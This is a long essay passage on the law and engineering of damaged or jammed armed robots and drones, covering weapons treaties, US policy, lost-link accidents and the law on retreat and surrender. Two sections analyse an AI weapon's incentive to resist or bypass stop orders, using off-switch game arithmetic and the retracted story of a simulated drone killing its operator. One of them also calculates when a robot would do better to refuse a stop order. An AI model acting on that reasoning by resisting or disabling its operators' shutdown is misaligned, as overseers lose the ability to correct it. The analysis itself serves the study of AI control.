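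The rule on anchored mines comes closest to a rule about damage. An anchored mine stays where the navy put it, so the navy can warn ships about it. If the cable breaks, the mine can still explode but the navy no longer controls where it goes, so the rule requires the mine to disarm itself. In an autonomous weapon system, target identification plays a similar role to the cable because it controls what the weapon attacks.

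Later rules on land mines set numerical limits on failure. Under the 1996 version of Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), at most 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an aircraft or gun scatters may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup can be as simple as a battery that runs flat, which needs no working sensor or radio. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it.

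None of these rules covers an armed ground robot that loses its camera. They apply to particular weapons, and their drafters could specify a simple trigger, such as a snapped cable or the passing of 30 days. Damage to a robot's target identification is usually partial, and the robot may be unable to detect it. But the treaties show that states have been willing to make designers responsible for stopping a weapon when nobody else can.

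### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

US policy comes closer to a general rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous weapons and remotely operated armed platforms. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

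The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 edition, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, counted jamming, other enemy actions and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, a list that easily covers battle damage. That edition defined an unintended engagement as one that harmed people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

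The rule on ending engagements has a gap, however. A robot with a cracked lens may still be within its time limit and area, so it would keep going unless someone had also set a limit on how far its image quality may fall. An automatic stop also does not relieve commanders and operators of responsibility. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that they must still use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the weapon's safety rules.

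The January 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, so a new edition was due by early September and its wording may differ.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Government experts meeting under the CCW agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding, a United Nations transcript records. A draft from December 2025, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), mostly restated existing law on this point: states may use such weapons only in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

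Two points in a later draft by the group's chair would matter more for a damaged machine. People would have to be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and only a human could change its targets and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both. But according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text's references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control.

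The law for a damaged autonomous weapon is likely to remain the general law of attack until 2028 at the earliest. The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Because the conference decides by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked it. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to a Guardian account relayed by LB.ua (2026).

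### What the operator at the crossing may do

At the crossing, the robot's damaged track does not directly affect whether the operator may fire. Because the camera is dead, the operator may not fire into the part of the approach it covered unless a drone overhead can show who is there. If a drone is available, the operator should check its picture in any case, because doing so is a feasible precaution.

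The unstable radio link can leave the operator firing on an outdated picture. A round takes about half a second to travel 400 metres, so if the picture froze five seconds before the shot, the operator last saw the target five and a half seconds before impact. A soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands in that time. The operator should therefore fire only short bursts while the picture is live, and stop when it freezes.

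The enemy riflemen are lawful targets even on Umbrello and Wood's view, because they can kill the infantry on the bridge. Once the last soldier has crossed, they can harm only the robot. They still wouldn't count as powerless, because the robot turns badly and they could probably get close enough to destroy it.

The military advantage of each burst also falls as the infantry get across. A risk to nearby civilians that was proportionate while 30 soldiers were exposed may be excessive once none are. But military advantage affects only how much incidental harm is acceptable, not who is a lawful target. If the operator can't tell who the figures near the water are, the operator must not fire in that direction, even if the infantry are still crossing and the robot may be lost.

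If the robot were an autonomous weapon system, planners would have to decide before the mission how much of its view it could lose, and for how long, before it had to hold its fire. If they set no limit and the robot killed civilians after losing a camera, the investigation should start with the planners.

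## Stop orders, recall and lost contact

The duty to suspend an attack means little if nobody can stop the weapon. An operator who learns that an attack has become unlawful or pointless relies on a chain of radios, software and switches to stop it, and damage or jamming can break that chain at any point. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remotely operated ground robots need a constant control link, which enemy jamming can interrupt.

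### From the order to a safe state

A stop order takes effect in five steps.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The operator picks an order and the control station transmits it | The console freezes, or the operator doesn't know that anything is wrong |
| Receiving | The machine's radio picks up the signal | Jamming drowns it out, or a splinter has broken the antenna |
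| Authentication | Software checks a code to confirm that an authorised person sent the order | The two ends hold different keys, or the enemy has captured a valid one |
| Execution | The software interrupts the task and the hardware responds | A damaged computer hangs, or a faulty trigger circuit keeps the gun firing |
| Safe state | The machine settles into a condition in which it endangers nobody, and reports this | A brake fails, or the report never arrives |

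The safe state depends on the machine and where it is. A ground robot can usually lock its gun and stand still, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying until it can land. A robot that halts on a bridge blocks everyone behind it. Operators therefore need separate orders to cease fire, withdraw and shut down.

A robot that rejects every order with a damaged authentication code will ignore real stop orders when jamming corrupts part of the signal, but if it accepts doubtful orders, the enemy can silence its gun. Designers could demand less proof for a cease-fire than for an order to shoot, because a false cease-fire doesn't make the robot shoot anyone. At the river crossing, however, a false cease-fire would endanger the infantry by stopping the robot's fire.

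Extra radio links help orders get through, but each one is also another route for a forged order. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes a Ukrainian delivery robot that switches automatically between 16 connection points, which is useful because heavy jamming can completely cut a Starlink satellite connection.

If permission to fire expires unless the operator renews it, silence also works as a stop order. But the enemy can then stop the gun by jamming the link.

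### The Predator crash of March 2016

An operator can also be wrong about whether the machine is still receiving orders. On 8 March 2016, a US crew in Nevada lost a Predator, an armed remote-controlled drone, on a combat support mission. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on the crash distinguishes the command link, which carries the crew's orders to the aircraft, from the return link, which sends back its instrument readings.

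The pilot's console froze and both links dropped at 14:54 GMT, during an update to the emergency mission, the route that a Predator should fly by itself when it stops receiving commands. The first step on the lost-link checklist was to switch off the command link, which would have kept the aircraft on its emergency route, but the crew couldn't do this from the frozen console. By 15:06 the crew had moved control to a second console, and both links came back for five to seven seconds. The display showed the aircraft flying its emergency route. Then the crew lost contact again because a satellite station had muted the signal.

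An instructor who was with the crew asked the station to unmute it. The command link came back, so the aircraft began following the crew's console again and turned away from its emergency route. The return link did not come back, so the crew could not see this and assumed that the aircraft was still flying home. The second console's throttle lever had been working as the camera's zoom control and was still pulled all the way back, which is the idle position for the throttle. With the engine idling, the aircraft descended to keep up its speed and probably hit the ground at about 15:21.

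The manufacturer thought wrong encryption keys had probably cut the return link. The investigator replied that crews lost that link too often for it to count as a significant factor. He blamed the crash on the idle throttle and the lack of a clear sign that the command link was still working.

The crew could probably have kept the aircraft on its way home by transmitting nothing. The same mistake could be worse with an armed ground robot, because an operator who believes the robot has lost contact and shut down may put down a controller that is still steering it.

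### Lost-link rules for the Reaper

The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2MQ-9V3* (2023) sets rules for the emergency mission of the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. Crews must check the datalink, the status of the emergency mission, and the fuel, oil, engine and electrical system at least once an hour. When a Reaper returns from beyond direct radio range, typically 70 nautical miles (130 km), pilots must delete each waypoint of the emergency route as the aircraft passes it, until the whole route lies within direct radio range of the crew that handles landings. Otherwise, a Reaper that lost its link near home might fly back to a distant waypoint.

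The manual leaves many decisions about faults to the pilot. A Reaper needs two working cameras to take off, for example, but if one fails in the air, the pilot in command decides whether to continue the mission.

A stored route is only useful if the computer that holds it still works. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on another Predator crash, on 7 January 2016, describes a memory fault in the flight computer that probably corrupted the emergency mission. When the command link failed, the aircraft headed for an unplanned waypoint and gradually descended into the ground. A hit could cause the same kind of failure, although enemy fire did not cause this one.

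Other Predators apparently never began flying home. One that lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 did not attempt its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017 was due* (2019). In another case, the U.S. Air Force reported that neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could confirm that the aircraft was near its emergency route. A third, carrying a Hellfire missile, disappeared over Afghanistan in July 2011 after losing its return link, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*. These are all accident reports, so they don't show how often the emergency mission works.

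### Five responses to a lost link

Returning is only one of the responses that designers can program, and each gives an enemy with a jammer a different advantage.

| Response | Main risk | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The machine abandons its task or follows an outdated route | A way to clear the position, and perhaps to follow the machine home |
| Hold | It uses up its battery or fuel in the open | A target that stays in one place |
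| Land or stop | Enemy troops reach it first | A machine and a weapon to collect |
| Continue | Nobody can call off an attack that has become unlawful | Little, unless the machine goes on to harm its own side |
| Self-destruct | The explosion kills people whom nobody has checked for | The destruction of the machine by radio |

Holding position makes sense if the link is likely to come back before the power runs out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a failing Reaper whose crew planned to crash it into the sea near a US vessel. They set it to loiter there shortly before the battery gave out and they lost contact. According to the investigators, the crew could have saved the aircraft at any point before losing contact by setting its emergency mission to return.

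Returning can also be the wrong choice. The U.S. Air Force reported that a Reaper with a failed generator flew towards a crew that was to make an emergency landing, but its battery was too low to land safely by the time they took control. Their supervisors told them to crash it in the mountains.

Ground robots that lose contact usually stop or get lost, according to TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics*. The Ukrainian start-up Lanka says its camera-based navigation lets a robot drive 100 metres without a connection, either staying on course or going back to the last point where the connection was stable. Going back to that point is a useful compromise between staying put and returning all the way, because the robot may give up only a short stretch of ground.

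A machine that loses contact may only keep travelling, or it may continue an attack. United24 Media's *Ukraine’s Vyriy Adds Cruise Control to FPV Drones to Outsmart Russian Jamming* describes a mode that keeps an attack drone at a steady height and speed on a pre-set course until the pilot regains contact. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes drones that a pilot flies close to the target and that can complete the strike after the signal degrades. Continuing an attack is more serious because the pilot may be unable to call off the drone if soldiers at the target surrender in the last seconds.

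Waiting before reacting to a lost link prevents some unnecessary retreats. Suppose poor reception drops the link at the crossing 60 times an hour for an average of 4 seconds, and gap lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which longer gaps are increasingly rare. A robot that withdraws after 10 seconds of silence would leave about five times an hour. If it waited 30 seconds, it would leave about once in 30 hours. But waiting hardly helps against deliberate jamming, because an enemy who knows the setting can jam the link for 31 seconds.

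The planners could instead base the robot's response on its task. The robot could lock its gun and stay put until the infantry are due to be across, then withdraw if it still has no link. It would provide no covering fire while it waited, but the enemy could not make it leave just by jamming the link, and the operator could use the gun again as soon as the link came back.

### Why a machine might disfavour being stopped

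All these responses depend on the machine following its program. A future autonomous weapon system that chose its own actions to maximise a reward could have a reason to avoid stop orders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the machine earns 100 points for finishing its task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that the operator will stop it. Accepting stop orders limits its expected score to 80 points, while switching off its receiver could raise that to as much as 100. The machine would have this incentive even without a survival instinct, because its reward depends on finishing the task.

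*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, analyses the problem mathematically. In it, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell a human what it intends to do and let the human decide. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose the robot at the crossing is deciding whether to fire at figures near the water. Firing is worth +10 if they are attackers and −20 if they are its own infantry, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that they are attackers. Firing without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human would let the robot fire at attackers and stop it from firing at its own infantry, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

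| Chance that firing is right | Fire without asking | Switch off | Defer | Gain over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 30% | −11 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a fully rational human than by acting or switching itself off, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the human's answer carrying information. If the off switch worked at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. A real stop order is evidence that firing would be a mistake, while a jammed radio is no evidence either way. A robot that loses its link can no longer defer, so at 60% its best option is to switch off or hold its fire.

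### Mistakes, forged orders and damage

The gain shrinks if the operator makes mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 14e to the 60% robot, because wrong answers block good shots worth 6 and allow bad ones that lose 8. Deferring is worth 4.6 at an error rate of 10% and nothing at 43%. Above that rate, the robot would do better to switch itself off.

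A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower operator error rate. At 90% confidence, deferring is worth 9 − 11e and firing without asking is worth 7, so the robot would bypass the operator and fire once the error rate passes 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch.

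Their general formula covers a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C

Δ is the gain from deferring. S measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers closely match the facts.

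Forged stop orders weaken that connection with the facts. Suppose the enemy replaces a share f of the operator's answers with an order to stop. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − f) to the 60% robot, so it is never worse than switching off. For the 90% robot it is worth 9(1 − f), which falls below 7 once f passes 22%. Enough forged stop orders could therefore give a confident robot a reason to ignore the real ones. A clever enemy would stop only the shots that were worth taking. If this made useful shots less likely to go ahead than harmful ones, S could become negative, and deferring would then never be the best option.

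Damage usually increases the gain from deferring to the operator. If a cracked lens lowers the robot's confidence from 90% to 60%, the gain rises from 2 to 6. This holds only if the robot detects the damage, because otherwise its confidence stays at 90%. The operator also needs a better view than the robot's, perhaps from a drone overhead, since a cracked lens misleads both of them if they share it. If damage cuts the robot's confidence to 30%, the robot gains less by deferring, because switching off is then almost as good.

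*The Off-Switch Game* also finds that a robot with more doubt than the facts justify does less useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that resists the switch and one that is too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the robot has to infer what the human wants from a signal, the robot again needs uncertainty to accept correction from a fallible human.

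The game covers a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy its operator's preferences. A simulated fighter trained to earn a fixed number of points for kills does not have that goal, and making it more uncertain about its surroundings would not change this.

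### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story of a military machine turning against its operator comes from a talk in London in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike, but the drone earned points for destroying sites. Hamilton said that when the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

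According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was*, Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the Air Force had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* confirms that the society added a notice to its website on 2 June 2023. The War Zone noted that Air Force headquarters might not know about every obscure test, but that is not evidence that this one happened.

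Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the incentive in his story is the same as in the 100-point example above. A penalty for killing the operator blocks only one way around a stop order. But the story makes sense only if the drone was able to fire without permission and a refusal merely cost it points. If it had needed permission for each strike, it could not have fired at the operator without it.

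The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks entirely, and suggested that a separate kill switch might have prevented the outcome. One version would be a relay that cuts power to the gun unless it keeps receiving an authenticated signal. This would work regardless of the training rewards, as long as the software could not control the relay or imitate the signal.

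### Refusing to attack and refusing to stop

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, proposes programming robots to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A robot that did so reliably would have to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. But the study also lists "refusing an otherwise-legitimate order" among the worries about autonomous robots. With a damaged camera, the same robot might mistake attacking soldiers for prisoners and refuse to defend its own side.

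There is a reasonable case for letting a machine refuse to attack. If it refuses wrongly, soldiers who needed its fire may die, but people can still use another weapon or correct the error. A machine that refuses to stop, however, keeps using force that nobody now authorises, and its operator may have no other way to correct its mistakes. Refusing to stop could also defeat the purpose of the rule on ending engagements in Directive 3000.09.

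The case for refusing to stop is strongest when stopping would get people killed. Suppose the robot at the crossing is a future autonomous weapon system and 20 soldiers are still on the bridge when the operator orders it to cease fire. If it obeys, the enemy can shoot at the soldiers freely. If the order is forged, ignoring it is not disobedience, because nobody with authority gave it. The decision is harder if the order is genuine but the operator wrongly believes that everyone is across.

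Suppose a robot is firing at what it identifies as enemy soldiers on a bridge when its operator orders it to stop. The robot concludes that the order is a mistake, but the operator may have learned from an overhead drone that the robot is firing at its own infantry or at civilians. The robot would receive the same order in either case. If continuing to fire is worth +10 relative to stopping when the order is mistaken, and −20 when it is correct, refusing is worthwhile only if the robot is right in more than two-thirds of the cases where it disagrees with the operator.

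Imagine 1,000 such orders, of which 50 are mistaken. An intact robot recognises 45 of the mistaken orders and wrongly objects to 19 of the correct ones, so it is right in 70% of its disagreements. A damaged robot recognises 35 and wrongly objects to 190, so it is right in only 16%. (These numbers are invented, but damage will often have this effect, because most orders are correct and a faulty sensor creates false objections to them.)

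By this calculation, the intact robot should refuse by a narrow margin. It could do better by obeying at once, reporting that there are soldiers on the bridge and asking the operator to confirm. If the order was a mistake, the infantry lose covering fire for the few seconds the operator needs to reverse it. If the link fails just after the order arrives, the operator can't reverse it, so planners should give the infantry commander at the river a second authenticated control to order the robot to resume firing.

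Without that second control, soldiers may die because the robot obeyed a mistaken order. But allowing the robot to refuse orders would be more dangerous. Designers would have to limit that permission to intact robots, and a robot with failed damage sensors could still classify itself as intact.

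## What military law asks of soldiers who retreat or surrender

Two separate bodies of law apply when a soldier stops fighting. Under its own military law, each state may punish its soldiers for leaving a fight or surrendering without good reason. The international law of armed conflict governs how the enemy must treat those who surrender. The two can treat the same act differently, as the table shows for a US soldier.

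| What the soldier does | Under US discipline | What the enemy may do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws on orders | Lawful | Attack |
| Leaves without permission to avoid combat | A crime | Attack |
| Surrenders a unit when fighting on is pointless and superiors are out of contact | Lawful | Capture, but not attack |
| Surrenders a position that could easily hold out | A crime | Capture, but not attack |
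| Tries to escape after capture | Expected | Shoot, but only as a last resort after a warning |

The infantry at the river crossing are withdrawing on orders, so their own army has no complaint against them. The enemy may still fire at them on the bridge and after they have crossed it.

### Leaving a fight

Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code, lists nine kinds of misbehaviour "before or in the presence of the enemy". As printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, they include running away, throwing away weapons, cowardly conduct, and willfully failing to do one's utmost against an enemy one has a duty to fight. A court-martial can impose the death penalty for any of them. In a 1952 opinion available on the legal website Counsel Stack, a US military appeals court traced the offence to the American Articles of War of 1776.

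The US Department of Defense's *Part IV Punitive Articles*, which explains the code for courts-martial, defines running away as an unauthorised departure to avoid actual or impending combat. The soldier need not literally run or be afraid. A soldier who falls back on a commander's orders commits no offence, even if he is frightened, because his departure is authorised.

Fear alone is not a crime. To convict a soldier of cowardly conduct, prosecutors must show that he refused or abandoned a duty because of fear. Genuine and extreme illness is a defence unless cowardice caused it.

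The rules depend more on a soldier's task than on his distance from the enemy. An anti-aircraft gunner miles behind the front can be "before the enemy" if his job is to stop an expected air attack. By that test, an operator who steers an armed robot from 10 km away can be too, and leaving the controls to avoid a fight could count as running away. Similarly, a sentry who moves a short distance has not left his post unless he can no longer do his job properly.

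### Giving up a position

Article 99 also punishes anyone who "shamefully" abandons or surrenders a unit, place or piece of military property that he has a duty to defend. The provision applies mainly to commanders. A surrender is shameful unless "the utmost necessity or extremity" justifies it. The manual doesn't specify how many casualties a commander must take, or how many days he must hold out, before surrender is justified.

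Article 100 makes it a crime to force a commander to surrender or abandon a position, or to try to. Words are not enough. A sailor breaks this article by locking the captain in a cabin to make him give up the ship, but not by begging him to do so. The article also makes it a crime to offer to surrender a force without authority. That authority normally comes from higher command, but the manual allows one exception, when further fighting has become fruitless and higher command cannot be contacted. A commander who loses radio contact may therefore gain the authority to surrender.

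The US Code of Conduct, which Eisenhower issued after the Korean War in *Executive Order 10631* (1955), is stricter in tone. In Article II, members of the armed forces promise never to surrender "of my own free will". Those in command also promise not to surrender their people "while they still have the means to resist". The current text, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Code of Conduct for Members of the United States Armed Forces*, replaces "my men" with "the members of my command" but keeps the condition. A US Marine Corps booklet calls the code "an ethical guide", so breaking it is not in itself a crime, although the same act may violate Article 99.

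Taken literally, a soldier with one loaded rifle still has the means to resist, even if firing it would achieve nothing. Official guidance has been somewhat softer. It has allowed surrender once soldiers have exhausted all reasonable means and their only alternative is certain death, which still demands a great deal of them but does not require them to die for no purpose.

British law contains similar offences without the language of shame or cowardice. Section 2 of the *Armed Forces Act 2006* makes it an offence, without reasonable excuse, to surrender "any place or thing" to an enemy or to abandon a place or thing that the person has a duty to defend or keep out of enemy hands. The *Naval Discipline Act 1957 (repealed)* used almost the same words, but with "lawful excuse". The 2006 act also requires anyone near the enemy to make every effort to carry out lawful commands, which would include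 a command to withdraw. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

A robot is a thing, so a British operator who left one to the enemy might have to explain why. Sparing a soldier from fetching it under fire would surely be a reasonable excuse.

### Admiral Byng and USS Pueblo

In 1756, Britain sent Admiral John Byng to relieve a fort on Minorca that a French army was besieging. He fought an indecisive battle against a French fleet of about the same size. His leading ships took heavy damage, while his own division, trying to keep its line in order, never got close enough to do much. Four days later, Byng's council of war agreed that another attack would not save the fort and that losing the fleet would endanger Gibraltar. Byng withdrew to Gibraltar, and the fort surrendered about a month later.

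A court martial acquitted Byng of cowardice but convicted him of failing to do his utmost. Parliament had made death the only penalty for that offence a few years earlier. The judges asked for mercy, King George II refused, and a firing squad shot Byng on the deck of a warship on 14 March 1757. William Blakeney, the general who had surrendered the fort after about ten weeks of siege, received a peerage.

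The contrast makes some sense, because Blakeney had held out for as long as anyone could expect and the court thought Byng had not. But Byng's council had sensible reasons to withdraw, and a death sentence was far too severe for what was at worst poor judgement in battle. Modern US law would give a court more room to be lenient, because the Article 99 offence of failing to do one's utmost requires a willful failure and the court can choose a lighter sentence.

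The US Navy treated Commander Lloyd Bucher much more leniently. On 23 January 1968, North Korean vessels surrounded his intelligence ship, USS Pueblo, off the North Korean coast. The Pueblo had two 12.7 mm machine guns, the same calibre as the Droid's, on exposed mounts under frozen covers. The North Koreans had cannon, torpedoes and fighter aircraft. Bucher did not fire, and he began following them towards port. When he stopped to give his crew more time to destroy secret papers and equipment, the North Koreans opened fire again and killed a sailor. They held the other 82 men for eleven months and tortured them.

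A naval court of inquiry recommended that Bucher face a court-martial, partly because he had let the North Koreans take his ship while he still had the power to resist. The Secretary of the Navy, John Chafee, dropped the case in 1969, saying the men had suffered enough.

Pueblo's crew literally had the means to resist, but using their two machine guns would probably have added to the dead without saving the ship. However, the ship was still in contact with a US station in Japan, so Bucher could not easily have relied on the exception for commanders who are cut off. His surrender also gave North Korea secret equipment and the ship itself, which it still has. Chafee decided what would happen to Bucher without settling whether he should have fought.

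Stalin's Order 227 of July 1942, known by its slogan "Not a step back!", is an extreme case. It set up penal units and placed armed detachments behind unreliable divisions to shoot "panic-mongers and cowards" on the spot. By mid-October, according to a Soviet secret police report, these detachments had detained about 140,000 soldiers, shot about 1,200 and sent more than 130,000 back to their units. Even under this order, commanders could retreat with permission from above.

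### Why armies punish unauthorised retreat

The obvious reason for these rules is that frightened soldiers under fire strongly want to leave, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to stay.

The rules would be useful even if every soldier were calm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten soldiers hold a position and each has a 10% chance of dying if they all stay. If one leaves while the others stay, his risk falls to 2% and theirs rises to 12%. If all ten run, the enemy chases them and each has a 30% chance of dying. If nine run, the one who stays has a 90% chance. Whatever the others do, each soldier is safer if he leaves, but if they all leave, their risk triples. A credible punishment makes leaving less attractive, so each soldier can stay with more confidence that the others will too. This reliance on one another is a large part of what armies call cohesion.

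An ordered withdrawal is different. In the same example, a commander can move some of the ten back while the rest cover them, and then arrange cover for the rest, so nobody gains safety by secretly leaving the others exposed. The commander also knows, or should know, whether another unit depends on the position.

The exceptions for hopeless situations reflect the value of soldiers' lives. If fighting on can no longer protect anyone or delay the enemy, a state gains very little by demanding more deaths. It may gain a reputation for never giving up, which could deter later attacks, but that is a poor reason to demand that a particular crew die.

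### The duty to spare people who give up

Once a soldier has surrendered, the enemy must spare him, even if his own army could try him for surrendering. The older term for this is giving quarter. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) traces how it began as a custom among Christian knights, who did not owe it to common soldiers, and became a rule for everyone. The Union army's Lieber Code of 1863 forbade its troops to refuse quarter, and the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 banned killing an enemy who had surrendered.

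Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids a commander to order that there be no survivors, to threaten this, or to fight on that basis. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight). Disabling wounds are enough to qualify, so an unconscious soldier does not have to signal surrender. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. This last condition conflicts with the US Code of Conduct, which tells prisoners to make every effort to escape.

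Article 42 protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Nobody may attack them on the way down, and if they land in enemy territory, they must get a chance to surrender before anyone attacks them, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. Paratroopers don't get this protection, because they jump in order to fight rather than to escape a failing aircraft.

A commander can also surrender a whole force or fortress by agreement, which is called a capitulation. The Hague rules require both sides to observe its terms scrupulously. A capitulation can include conditions, such as safe passage for the garrison, but an individual soldier must surrender unconditionally. It also means the enemy doesn't have to judge the intentions of thousands of people one by one. In 1971, about 93,000 Pakistani soldiers surrendered to the Indian army, according to Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute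 (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*.

### What counts as surrender

The treaties do not set out exactly how to surrender on land, and most military manuals add little. Buchan therefore draws a three-part test from what states do and from the purpose of the rule:

1. The person must do something that clearly shows he will take no further part in the fighting.
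2. The enemy must reasonably be able to notice it in the circumstances.
3. The person must submit unconditionally to the enemy's authority.

Surrender requires a positive act, and the safest signal is laying down weapons and raising both hands. A soldier taken by surprise may raise his hands while still carrying a weapon. A white flag is less reliable. French and Belgian manuals list it as a sign of surrender, but the US position is that it only signals a wish to negotiate. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. Apparently one group had wanted to surrender and another had not, and the second group may not have seen the flag.

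Soldiers do not signal surrender merely by doing nothing or being outgunned. Buchan finds no general duty to invite enemies to surrender before attacking them, even when their position is hopeless. Human rights law may require such an invitation in some civil wars, when the state already controls the situation and could make an arrest, but courts disagree.

A soldier who surrenders must do so in a way the enemy can notice. In the 1991 Gulf War, US tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers inside, including some who had tried to surrender. A US report argued that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that the enemy will not see his signal or will be unable to halt the assault. That is fair, but attackers must also make reasonable efforts to look for a surrender. Buchan gives the example of a commander who has pinned down an enemy at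 a distance and has night-vision goggles. If using them would not compromise the mission, he should check for a surrender before he attacks.

It is harder to say whether an attacker can ignore a surrender because he cannot take prisoners. The crew of a US Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. Buchan agrees with a critic who called this advice "dogmatic and wrong".

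The US military manual gives the lawyer's position some support, because it requires that accepting the surrender be feasible. Jasutis and colleagues describe anti-aircraft gunners who shoot at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second crew cannot land to take them prisoner, but the surrender is infeasible to accept mainly because the crew has no time to react. If the aircraft could circle and keep watching the gunners, the case for killing them would be much weaker because, as Buchan notes, the rule forbids attacking people who have surrendered but does not require anyone to detain them.

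The Russian soldiers who wrote their surrender on cardboard in front of a Ukrainian robot in 2025 probably met the first two parts of the test, because the message was clear and the operators could read it through a camera. Their surrender remained valid only as long as they followed instructions.

Surrender requires unconditional submission, so a person who has surrendered must keep obeying reasonable orders, such as to lie down or stay silent. During the Falklands War, the head of the British army's legal services advised that British troops still under fire from some Argentines could stay where they were and tell those who were surrendering to come to them. But captors may not order people into crossfire or shoot them for refusing to go.

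The official commentary on the protocol treats several acts as hostile, including trying to contact one's own side and destroying equipment, even one's own army's. A crew with orders to destroy its secret equipment should therefore do so before it surrenders, because it may lose its protection if it continues afterwards. This makes the timing of a surrender very difficult for a captain in Bucher's position.

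### Soldiers who retreat without surrendering

Retreating soldiers do not pass the first part of the test, so the enemy may keep shooting at them. In 1991, US forces attacked Iraqi troops who were clearly retreating, and critics objected. The US Department of Defense replied that a retreating force remains dangerous. It cited the 1950 march from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, when withdrawing US marines and attached troops defeated two Chinese armies despite being outnumbered four to one. Retreating soldiers can also regroup or take up a new defensive position.

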